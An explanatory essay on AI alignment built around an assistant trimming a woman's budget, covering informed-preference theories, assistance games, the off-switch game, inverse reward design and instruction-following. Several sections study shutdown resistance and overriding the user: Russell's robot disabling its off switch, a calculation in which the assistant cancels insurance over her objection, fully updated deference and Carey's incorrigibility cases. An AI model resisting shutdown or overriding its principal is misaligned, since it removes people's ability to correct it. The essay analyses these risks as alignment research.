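Even a perfect adviser might have no authority over her. Rosati worries that becoming fully informed could change a person so much that the result no longer speaks for who she actually is. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes a similar intuition behind desire-based theories, that the goals by which we judge someone's life should not be completely alien to her own. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty with a version of Fred who is a hunter-gatherer and has never heard of AI. Fred would need years of education before he could specify how an AI should work, and present-day Fred might not recognise the person he had become.

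A dog with full information would be so different from the real dog that we would hardly rely on it to decide what the real dog should eat. Maya is closer to her fully informed self than the dog is to its own, but it isn't obvious that she is close enough if that self has memorised every medical record in the country and thinks in concepts she could not learn.

Letting Maya choose how she reflects restores some of the connection between her and the values she reaches. She might trust herself after a weekend of reading and a talk with her aunt, but not after a thousand years alone with a computer. Laukkonen and colleagues make a related distinction between consented guidance, in which people authorise a system to help them act on their higher-order goals, and imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. If Maya chose the weekend of reading and the talk, she has some reason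 to accept the result, even if another method would have given a different one.

However, she may choose badly. She may be torn between two methods, choose one when tired that she would reject the next morning, or choose one that protects her from learning anything uncomfortable. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter worries that many people's social surroundings make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Letting such people choose their own procedure may leave their extrapolated values no better informed than their present ones, but requiring them to learn more first means choosing part of the procedure for them.

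It is also unclear why Maya's views about *how to think* should outrank her other views. If she picks a method that prioritizes consistency and discovers that it would make her give up her brother, she could reasonably take this as a reason to reject the method.

### Where does the checking stop?

If we correct Maya's choice of method by asking which one she would choose if she were wiser, we need a method for making her wiser, and she could be mistaken about that one too. Any limit on the process raises the same problem. If she reflects for a month with ten advisers, a second month or an eleventh adviser might have caught an error. For each procedure we can describe a slightly better one that checks it, and no fact about the world determines where to stop.

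The regress would be harmless if more checking eventually stopped changing the answers, but nobody has shown that this would happen. Full information also may not help with the hardest conflicts. Maya has to weigh her brother's comfort against her own security, and if she can't work out how to do that from what she knows now, it's unclear why knowing the rest of the facts would help.

Yudkowsky tolerated some arbitrariness. Different starting definitions of volition might lead to the same end point or to different ones. If several end points were acceptable and each was best by its own standard, he was content with any of them, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He compared the programmers' influence to that of a bird chirping outside their window, since small causes affect the future anyway. This attitude is reasonable when all the outcomes are good, but the stakes are higher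 in Maya's case. Following the first Maya's budget wastes $3,600 a year in expected value by the second Maya's standards (the $9,000 that insurance is worth to her, minus its price), while keeping the insurance wastes $1,800 by the first Maya's standards.

Recent assessments are divided. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) answers five objections, including that reconstructing a person's informed preferences is infeasible and relies on dubious normative commitments. It admits that significant conceptual and practical challenges remain, but concludes that philosophers and welfare economists are justified in relying on specific versions of the theory. This use is more modest than Christiano's, because an economist comparing two policies can tolerate a rough estimate of what people would want, while a machine that maximises U would act on every error in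 the definition.

Kazeev and Phan are more sceptical about using such preferences in AI training. They think that asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false is a real improvement, but only a partial one, because people's existing opinions can distort their answers and because accuracy should depend on reality, not on what anyone prefers. They would train AI to be competent within firm limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and allow for different values within them. But they defend these limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would actually want. So they also appeal to reflection, but they use it to settle a few general standards instead of a whole utility function.

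Another response is to treat the reflective self as an adviser rather than a judge. If Maya learns that a wiser version of herself would drop the insurance, she has a new fact to consider, and she can follow the advice or ignore it. She may have to *decide* how much her brother matters, because there may be no answer for her to discover. This makes it much less important to find the one correct procedure for reflection, but it also removes the hope that a machine could work out her values without her.

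Yudkowsky recommended something similar for friends helping each other. He thought a person helping Fred should not go beyond what Fred would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. By this standard, the assistant could tell Maya that her employer doesn't refund the gym fee, and could cancel the membership once she agreed, but it could not impose either of the two budgets.

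## The view that a machine should stay uncertain, ask and hold back

Maya has gone to bed, so the assistant cannot ask her about the insurance until morning. It can leave the insurance alone until then and cancel the streaming services tonight, because she could restart them in a minute. People who hold the fourth view want machines designed to work this way. They accept that a machine may never settle on one correct reading of Maya, and they ask how it should act while it remains uncertain.

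The best-known advocate is Stuart Russell, who worked with Ng on inverse reinforcement learning. He starts from a difficulty with any machine that has a fixed goal. A robot that has to fetch the coffee cannot fetch it if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. Russell's remedy is to leave the machine uncertain about the goal. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, state his proposal as three principles:

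1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

A machine that is uncertain what Maya wants treats her "stop" as evidence that its plan was bad for her, and so as a reason to stop. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses the standard definition of a *corrigible* system, one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Proponents of this view hope that uncertainty about the goal will make a machine corrigible without a separate rule requiring it to accept correction.

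### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expressed this idea as a game between two cooperating players, a person and a machine. Researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. It consists of:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions for the person, a_H, and another for the machine, a_M
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
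- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters* θ, each of which describes one set of preferences that the person might have
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_M; θ), which gives both players the same reward
- a prior over the starting state and θ
- a discount factor γ

At the start, the person knows θ and the machine knows only the prior. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choices and receive the reward. The best pair of policies is the one that maximises

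E[ Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_M,t; θ) ].

For Maya, θ would include how much she cares about insurance, whether she enjoys delivered dinners, and everything else that affects how good an outcome is for her. The machine does not adopt her tastes. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it makes her coffee but does not come to want coffee itself.

Because the two share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the machine to learn, although nobody added either to their goals. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person makes two items while the machine watches. The machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

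Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the machine, she would make two staples. The machine would infer only that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If she makes one of each, the machine can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own two items but gains about 4 overall. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that she acts as if the machine were not there, so it would lead both players to the worse result.

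Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ, so the machine doesn't need to keep a record of how it arrived at that belief. Finding the policies is still very hard, because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn later. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the difficulty by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational.

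### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the assistance game to a single decision. The machine has a plan worth U to the person. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, she either allows the plan, which yields U, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

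Suppose the plan is to cancel Maya's insurance, and that cancelling is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1.

- Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.
- Switching off yields 0.
- If Maya never makes a mistake, waiting yields 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

Waiting is better than acting by 2, because it lets Maya prevent a loss of 20 that has a 10% chance of happening. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person chooses rationally. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the plan could either help or harm the person.

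In many planning problems, a machine can replace an uncertain reward with its average and behave exactly as before. This works only if the machine cannot learn more about the reward. Here the average is 7, and a machine that used only the average would calculate no gain from waiting. But Maya's decision depends on U, so the machine can learn about U by waiting for it. Lightning could also switch the machine off, but it is as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, so the machine has no reason to risk being struck.

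Now suppose that Maya makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the plan is good or bad for her. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.1 × ε × (−20) = 9 − 11ε.

At an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 7.9, so the assistant should still wait. At 20%, waiting is worth 6.8, less than the 7 from acting, so the assistant should cancel the insurance without asking. The two options are equal at 2/11, or about 18%. Maya rejecting a cancellation that would have helped her accounts for 9 of the 11 points of loss, so the assistant bypasses her mainly because it estimates that she is too cautious.

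Sometimes a machine should bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They also consider a version of the Boltzmann rule, in which worse mistakes are rarer. If Maya wrongly rejects a cancellation worth +10 about 12% of the time, then at the same noise level she wrongly approves one worth −20 only about 2% of the time. Waiting is again worth about 7.9.

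The machine needs an error model to calculate any of these figures, and it cannot get one from Maya's behaviour alone. It also needs to represent its uncertainty about what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the problem as a game in which chance first draws U. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version treats an irrational person as someone trying to minimise her own utility. In their model, the person has limited rationality, and the machine learns her utility from some preferences she tells it. They prove that the machine stays under her supervision only if it tracks how uncertain its estimate is, which a standard neural network that outputs a single best guess does not do.

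### Treating a stated goal as evidence

Maya was thinking about ordinary months when she wrote "Cut my monthly spending", so her words are little evidence of what she would want in a month when she breaks a leg. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies this idea to reward functions. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to cross different kinds of terrain. She never considers lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function as written drives into the lava and is destroyed.

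Inverse reward design treats the stated goal as evidence about the true one. It assumes that a designer tends to choose a goal that works well in the setting she designed it for. If g is the stated goal and r is a candidate for the true goal, we can write this as

P(g | r) ∝ exp(β × V_r(g)).

V_r(g) is the amount of true reward r that a machine would collect in the original setting by pursuing goal g, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses good goals. Bayes' rule then gives P(r | g) ∝ P(g | r) × P(r). According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the calculation requires knowing which goals the designer could have chosen and how the machine would have behaved under each.

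Alice's original setting contained no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour there. Her choice of goal therefore does not favour either of them. The robot should keep both, weighted by their prior probabilities, and take both into account when it plans.

Suppose a robot gains 20 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps across the lava, and the detour takes 10 steps around it. The direct route scores 16 if lava is harmless but −84 if the robot loses 100 points for crossing it. The detour scores 10 in either case, so a robot that chooses the plan with the best worst case takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations suggested that this kind of cautious planning helps a robot avoid the side effects of a badly specified goal.

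The assistant would notice that Maya's request fits both a woman who cares only about the total and one who also cares about large hospital bills. A cautious plan would keep the insurance. But the same caution would stop the assistant from switching her to a cheaper insurer she had never heard of, even if the cover was better. If the assistant considered every conceivable reading, almost any new step would look disastrous under at least one of them. Inverse reward design therefore still needs a prior that excludes absurd readings.

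### When a question is worth asking

The assistant could avoid much of this caution by asking, but answering questions takes time that Maya wanted to save by delegating the job. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, propose that an assistant ask only when it expects the benefit of the answer to its decision to exceed the burden of the question. For the insurance, the right answer is worth 9 − 7 = 2, so the assistant should ask if the burden on Maya is less than 2. If she answers wrongly 10% of the time, the limit falls to 0.9.

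A common alternative is to ask whatever reduces uncertainty the most, which could waste a question on how fond Maya is of her flat.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, works with an ordinary language model and needs no further training:

1. The model proposes a few possible intentions behind the request and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It drafts several questions and simulates how a person with each intention would answer them.
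3. After each simulated answer, it updates the scores and estimates the value of the best action.
4. It asks the best question if the expected result, minus the cost of asking, is better than acting now.

Researchers tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. With examples of other users' preferences in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of the preferences of users like those in the examples and 56% for new kinds of users. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one-eleventh as many questions.

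In a second test, the system answered ambiguous questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked less and relied on their corrections, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. Relying on corrections is sensible for a trivia question but dangerous for an insurance policy, since Maya might not discover the mistake until she is in hospital. All the users in the main tests were language models. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful because it leads to a better one.

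An assistant can also be unsure for reasons unrelated to the person. It may know which shirt Maya wants but not which button orders it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, prompts a model to report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. If its uncertainty about the request reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user. Matsnev tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which had missing details, and scored each method by F1, which rewards an agent for asking when details are missing and penalises unnecessary questions. On the household tasks, the average F1 of five models was 73% higher than with a single confidence score, and 36% higher than with a method that also kept a record of past confidence scores. The method relies on the model to report its own uncertainty, and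 models tend to be overconfident.

### Learning to assist in practice

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one around the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person starts building a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see, so the assistant has to work out where to help. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns a point, and each incorrect placement or removal loses one.

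A standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong. In AssistanceZero, one part of the neural network predicts the finished house and another predicts the person's next action. The program uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess.

Paired with a simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated a human expert built about 3%. Sixteen people then built houses with each assistant and rated its helpfulness out of 5. AssistanceZero averaged 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. When AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the person removed one extra block, it removed the rest.

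Much of this depended on the model of the person. Real people had finished 80% of the house in 10 minutes. Simulated people who tried to maximise their reward finished almost all of it in that time, and the assistants trained with these simulated people were the least effective. The best model combined planning with imitation of recorded players and finished 75%. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

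The experiment is good evidence that machines can plan under great uncertainty about a goal, but it is weaker evidence about values. The players had a blueprint, and the researchers knew the correct answer and the kind of houses that people build. Nobody has a correct answer for Maya's life against which to count the assistant's mistakes.

A person may be unable to convey a goal to a machine even when the machine has considered that goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The person goes first and wants one of two shapes. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot initially assigns probability b to her wanting A.

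Suppose that she wants A and puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it reasons that everyone who wants A would do this, but so would half of the people who want B, since they can place their two blocks in either order. Its probability for A rises to

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b was 20%, the result is 33%, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have become certain that she wanted B and put its own block at the side. Whenever b is below one third, she gets B whatever she does.

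Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects her to think about how it will interpret her move. Someone who wanted B could show it by starting on top, without giving anything up. A block at the side must therefore mean A, and the robot becomes certain of A from any starting belief. They prove that one round of such reasoning gives the best possible result when both players are fully rational and every goal has its own signal that can be sent without giving anything up.

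Lazarski and Fernández Fisac checked this with calculations for the two-shape game but did not test it on people. If someone who wants B puts her first block at the side without thinking, their robot builds A, while the simpler robot with a 20% prior would have built B. Milli and Dragan's experiment suggests that such people are common, even among those trying to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control over the outcome even when its model of them is inaccurate. That helps someone who notices what the robot is doing and has another chance to signal.

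A person and a machine could also learn each other's signals over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person whose preference may change in each of T rounds. In each round, the machine sees what she does, responds, and then sees the reward. The paper compares their total reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round approaches zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If both players start with a shared code that links her actions to its policies, the total shortfall grows roughly as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

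Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction higher than 63%, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. This is a worst-case limit, and many real games should be easier. But the guarantee holds only if the person also follows a learning algorithm and her preferences don't depend on what the machine has done. Maya doesn't use an algorithm to choose her dinner, and a year of home-cooked meals might change what she likes.

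### When the machine has nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, the assistant waits because Maya may know something it does not. As the assistant learns more, the benefit of waiting shrinks. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the probability that cancelling is good for her changes.

| Probability that cancelling is good for Maya | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which the assistant acts |
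|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

An assistant that is 99.9% sure will override Maya unless she is right at least 99.8% of the time. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Once a machine has learned everything it expects to learn from people, their objections no longer give it a reason to stop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the extreme case, that a machine certain about U is willing to wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

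They do not find this surprising, because a machine that knows what Maya wants and understands the situation as well as she does will do what she wants anyway. They add that she may know facts the machine lacks. Even an assistant that knows her preferences perfectly should hesitate if she objects to cancelling the insurance, because she may have found a lump that morning and told nobody.

This reply is correct about a machine whose certainty is justified. But people want an off switch mainly for machines that are confident and wrong, and those machines make the same calculation as ones that are right. If a machine ignored Maya, she could not tell from the outside which kind it was.

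Designers could try to keep the assistant permanently uncertain, for example by giving it a very broad prior. That helps only if Maya can resolve the uncertainty. Neither she nor the assistant may know whether she would go on supporting her brother after years of reflection. If her "stop" gives the assistant no evidence about that question, it will average over the possibilities and act on the result, even though it is still uncertain.

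Benavoli and colleagues instead give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers task performance only to break ties. In an ordinary utility function, enough extra task value could outweigh any fixed penalty for disobedience. Lexical priority rules this out, so the machine's confidence in its plan no longer affects whether it obeys. The drawback is that designers add obedience as a separate rule instead of deriving it from uncertainty. They must also define what counts as evading a shutdown, and the rule does not cover smaller corrections, such as Maya telling the assistant to leave one bill alone.

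### When the right reading is not among the hypotheses

Suppose the programmers assumed people value insurance only for the money it saves. Under every hypothesis the assistant has about Maya, cancelling her insurance is worth between +5 and +15 to her. In fact she is terrified of being uninsured, and cancelling would be worth −20. When she says "stop", she is wrong under every hypothesis, so the assistant has to treat her objection as a mistake. Waiting can only reduce the value it expects, so it cancels.

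More evidence would not lead the assistant to her real preferences, because it gave them a prior probability of zero. If she objects every day for a month, the assistant will conclude that she is extremely unreliable.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed scenarios in which a programmer's errors in the reward function remove a machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The off-switch theorem does not apply to these scenarios because it assumes that the machine's prior covers the person's real preferences. In practice, a prior could easily omit them. REVOIR, for example, considered five possible intentions at a time in its question-answering test. It can propose new ones as the conversation continues, which is better than using a fixed list, but it can act only on intentions that the language model generates.

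A natural repair is to add a "none of the above" hypothesis and give it more weight whenever a person does something the other hypotheses made unlikely. The assistant could then treat a month of Maya's objections as evidence that it had misunderstood her. The designers would have to decide how unlikely the behaviour must be to count, and what the machine should do when it has no idea what she wants. Stopping is a sensible default for an assistant about to cancel insurance, but not for a car on a motorway.

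Carey recommends looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. He would rather depend on one small module that engineers have verified than on an entire prior and reward function being correct. He also describes difficulties with simple ways of building such a module into a machine that learns values. Still, his argument weakens the claim that uncertainty alone will keep a machine corrigible and gives designers a strong reason to add a separate safeguard.

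Assistance games avoid deriving values from behaviour by assuming that the person has a utility function and using her behaviour to estimate it. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects more broadly that this assumption is itself a claim about values. If Maya's concerns for her brother and for her own security have no common measure, every hypothesis in Θ is wrong about her, because each one puts both on a single scale.

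Benavoli and colleagues accept part of this. Someone who cannot compare two options may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that assumes she can always rank them will treat her as an unreliable judge. In the off-switch game, that gives it less reason to listen to her. They would let people say that they cannot choose, and have the machine learn an incomplete ranking. Spizzirri replies that the machine must eventually act, so it will have to weigh the options itself, pick one arbitrarily, or ask the person every time. If Maya cannot say whether $300 should go to her brother or towards her insurance, the assistant can leave both payments unchanged, but that is also a choice and saves her no money.

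## The view that a machine should aim at less than a person's values

Maya asked for lower bills. An assistant can find her a cheaper gym without knowing how she weighs her brother against her own security, or what she would want after years of reflection. People who hold the fifth view would build the assistant for this smaller job, though they disagree about how to define it. Some want a machine to learn what a person is currently trying to do, some want it to follow instructions, and others want it to meet the standards of a good assistant.

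### Learning what someone is trying to do now

Christiano describes two extremes in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end, a machine learns someone's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. It might spend years on subgoals the person would never have chosen, because it predicts that these will serve the person better. At the narrow end, it learns the person's present subgoals, such as fixing a bug in a program without introducing new ones. It may correct errors, but only those the person would recognise as errors.

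An ambitious assistant that inferred that Maya's job caused her money troubles might start applying for other jobs for her. A narrow assistant would learn that she wants to spend less without changing her life much, and point out that she pays for a gym she rarely visits.

Christiano thought the ambitious aim was very hard because it depends on questions that people answer inconsistently, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's. The machine would also have to extend their answers to matters nobody has yet had to decide, such as what to do with technologies that don't exist. He doubted that there is a single "what I want" in many of these cases. A narrow learner can leave such questions unanswered and still do at least as well as a person would.

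The drawback is that a clever machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and people will want to use those plans. Christiano thought narrow learning could get further towards such plans than it first appears. People have some subgoals that are clear and very general, such as gaining resources, understanding the world better and staying in control of their machines. A machine could use its full abilities to pursue these and leave the results under human control. It could also help people deliberate by catching mistakes they would want to avoid whatever their deeper values. If Maya multiplies a monthly premium by 10 to get the annual cost, the assistant can correct her without knowing how much she fears debt. People with capable assistants might also carry out very sophisticated plans one short-term goal at a time.

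Gaining resources is a less neutral goal than it sounds, though. The quickest way to leave Maya with more money is to stop paying her brother. So an assistant that tried to increase her savings as inventively as it could would still need to know what she wants the money for. Christiano himself wrote that we don't yet understand very well how narrow learning relates to the problem of controlling superintelligent machines.

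Shah argues for the narrow aim because it lets feedback correct a machine's errors. He compares ambitious value learning to programming a car to drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles without sensors. The programmer would have to predict the weather, the road surface and every other car, and small errors would accumulate. A car that drove in a straight line one degree off course would be about 17 metres off after a kilometre, but nearly 10 kilometres off by Los Angeles. A car with sensors can correct the error while it is small. Similarly, a utility function fixed in advance has to give the right answer in every future situation, while a machine that keeps learning what people want only has to be roughly right until the next correction.

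But the driver knows she is going to Los Angeles, while people often don't know their own goals. Shah acknowledges this difference. It means someone also has to look after the process by which people find out what they want, and prevent the machine from manipulating it. Another difficulty is that a machine that maximises its current estimate of the reward has a reason to switch off its own learning, because further learning would steer it away from what that estimate rates best. Uncertainty about the reward can weaken this incentive, as it does in the off-switch game.

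Shah also questioned why a machine should have an explicit utility function at all. A common argument is that people could exploit a machine whose choices were inconsistent, so a superintelligent machine must maximise some utility function, and designers can only try to make it the right one. Shah replies that *any* behaviour maximises some utility function, so we can't predict how a real machine will behave from the fact that it maximises one. If machines pursue dangerous long-term goals, it will probably be because people built them to pursue goals, and people could build other kinds of machine.

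### "Do what I mean, and check"

An assistant that follows instructions has to learn what Maya means by her words, which is a smaller task than learning everything she wants. Seth Herd argues for this target in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of tasks as people can. Herd proposes that an AGI's central goal be to do what its principal has told it to do, and would tell it to do in the future. He calls this "do what I mean and check".

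He takes a good employee as his model for the machine. A good employee preparing a report for the first time tells the boss which figures they will use and when they expect to finish. If they have to sell more of one product, they don't do it by taking customers from the company's other product. Even if they are quite sure that the boss needs a holiday, they ask before clearing the boss's calendar, because most people would dislike having that decision made for them. They also avoid actions that would make it hard to follow new instructions later, such as spending the entire budget for a new European division before the boss has seen the plan.

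An assistant like this would have a list ready for Maya in the morning. It might offer to cancel the streaming services and the gym membership, ask whether she wants to look at the insurance, and leave her brother's money alone unless she brought it up.

Herd thinks this is easier than giving a machine human values because nobody has to solve ethics first. The principal can tell the machine to stop, ask how it would interpret an instruction before giving it, and correct a misunderstanding with another instruction. A machine that roughly follows instructions can therefore help people improve how well it follows them. Herd assumes there will be time for this, with months or years passing between machines that are nearly as capable as people and machines that are far more capable. He concedes that the scheme might not work if the change were much faster. A machine that took the goal to an extreme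 might kill its principal after the first instruction so that no one could interrupt it.

In his later post, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd is less optimistic about how easy the target is, but even more convinced that developers will choose it. One problem he describes affects the target's main attraction, that the machine will stop when told. Developers train current models to complete the latest instruction, which could give a capable assistant the same reason to keep Maya from typing "Stop" that Russell's coffee robot has to disable its off switch.

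Herd considers making the next instruction more important than the current one, but this would give the machine a reason to resist shutdown, since it can't follow instructions once it is switched off. He therefore suggests a ranked list, in which the machine's first priority is to shut down when told, its second is to remain open to new instructions, and its third is to carry out the latest one. He finds this uncomfortably like a "clumsy hack", though one that developers may well try. Like the lexical priority that Benavoli and colleagues would give to shutdown, the list makes obedience a separate rule.

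Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. Herd worries about how these aims will interact in a system with memory. If the system thinks about what its goals mean and remembers its conclusions, its later behavior changes, and the result is harder to predict when several goals compete. He adds that a perfectly obedient machine would carry out foolish or malicious instructions too, and that this becomes more dangerous as more people control such machines.

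A commenter under the post argued that lists of forbidden requests will not keep up with what more capable systems can do, so the machine will have to weigh the likely consequences for other people, which requires understanding human values and applying them well. Herd agreed that smarter systems should think through possible harms. He still hopes that instruction-following can be an intermediate step. It would then only have to work well enough for people to use instruction-following machines to solve the harder problem of giving a machine good values.

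### The standards of a good assistant

If Maya's request stops her brother's $300, he stands to lose more from it than she does, even though he never gave the assistant an instruction. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes aligning an assistant with standards that suit its role, and having everyone with a relevant stake negotiate those standards.

Proponents of this view accept reward functions for limited tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort, so one number can describe what they want fairly well. Proponents don't think this works for everything a person wants in life. People who rate a chatbot's replies, for example, often judge how well a reply follows the instructions rather than whether it is good for the user overall. A model of their ratings may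 therefore be a poor guide outside the kind of task they rated.

Preferences also change, sometimes in ways that more information cannot explain. Someone may take up an art form in order to learn to appreciate it. In such cases there may be no better-informed preference for the machine to serve. If it serves the current preferences instead, the easiest way to satisfy them may be to change them. Some preferences are also unacceptable to other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that a general assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant, while a machine with a more limited job should meet the standards for that job.

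One plausible standard is that an assistant must not let a client's health insurance lapse without her explicit consent. Earlier, the assistant's decision reversed when its prior that Maya was indifferent rose from 75% to 80%. Under this standard, it would keep the insurance in force at both figures, and at 99%, unless she explicitly agreed to let it lapse. If Maya turns out not to care about it, waiting until morning has cost her about $15, one day's share of the premium.

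Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour setting such standards by *contractualism*, the view that the right principles are those the people affected could agree on through a fair process. Nobody could negotiate over every bill, so *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that machines approximate what the parties would agree to, using methods that take less effort. For Maya and her brother, that might mean a rule that the assistant gives notice before it ends a payment someone depends on, which would give him time to adjust while leaving her in control of her money.

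They might still disagree about whether the notice should be a week or three months. The paper also gives several candidates for the ideal that machines should approximate, including the solution that no one could reasonably reject and the one with the greatest total benefit. If the brother needs the money more than Maya does, the solution with the greatest total benefit might require her to keep paying. An agreement that people *would* reach is also no easier to observe than the wishes Maya would have after reflection.

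Shah gives a more practical reason to learn norms. Nobody has to tell a cleaner not to break the vases, and children learn many unwritten rules of this kind, so learning norms is probably easier than learning everything a person values. He thinks catastrophes come mostly from machines that haven't learned what *not* to do. If machines avoid those mistakes, people can keep improving them and stay in charge of where things are going.

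However, existing norms developed among people, who have limited time and energy. A customer may ask an insurer for a discount, and no norm limits how often, because hardly anyone would ring every four minutes for a week. An assistant could do that for thousands of customers at once without breaking any existing norm. Shah recognises that powerful AI may change the world quickly enough to require new norms.

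### Putting the standards in writing

AI companies now write down how their models should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude and OpenAI does in its Model Spec. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the name *values-as-text* for an approach that includes such documents. The developer describes the desired behaviour in ordinary language and relies on a language model to work out what the description requires in each case.

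Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on this ability. Its instruction to find the most plausible interpretation resembles Herd's "do what I mean", while its instruction to attend to unstated standards is closer to the idea of a good assistant. An AI that followed both would almost certainly protect Maya's rent. But no general document can specify whether she would rather give up restaurants or halve her brother's allowance.

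Edelman and colleagues criticise this approach because plain text does not specify what a value is. It can list a political slogan or a passing taste alongside a deep commitment without distinguishing them. They expect developers to keep patching vague principles as they fail in new settings. Their example is AI moderators that ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs.

Edelman and colleagues would prefer *thick models of value*, which would give values and norms a definite structure and include the reasons behind them. An assistant might work out that someone who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. For Maya, such a model might record that she pays for insurance *in order to* avoid debt, so the assistant would know that a cheaper policy must still protect her from it. This could help, but they admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical,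 with few implementations. Someone would also have to decide which of Maya's reasons to record.

### Principles need interpretation too

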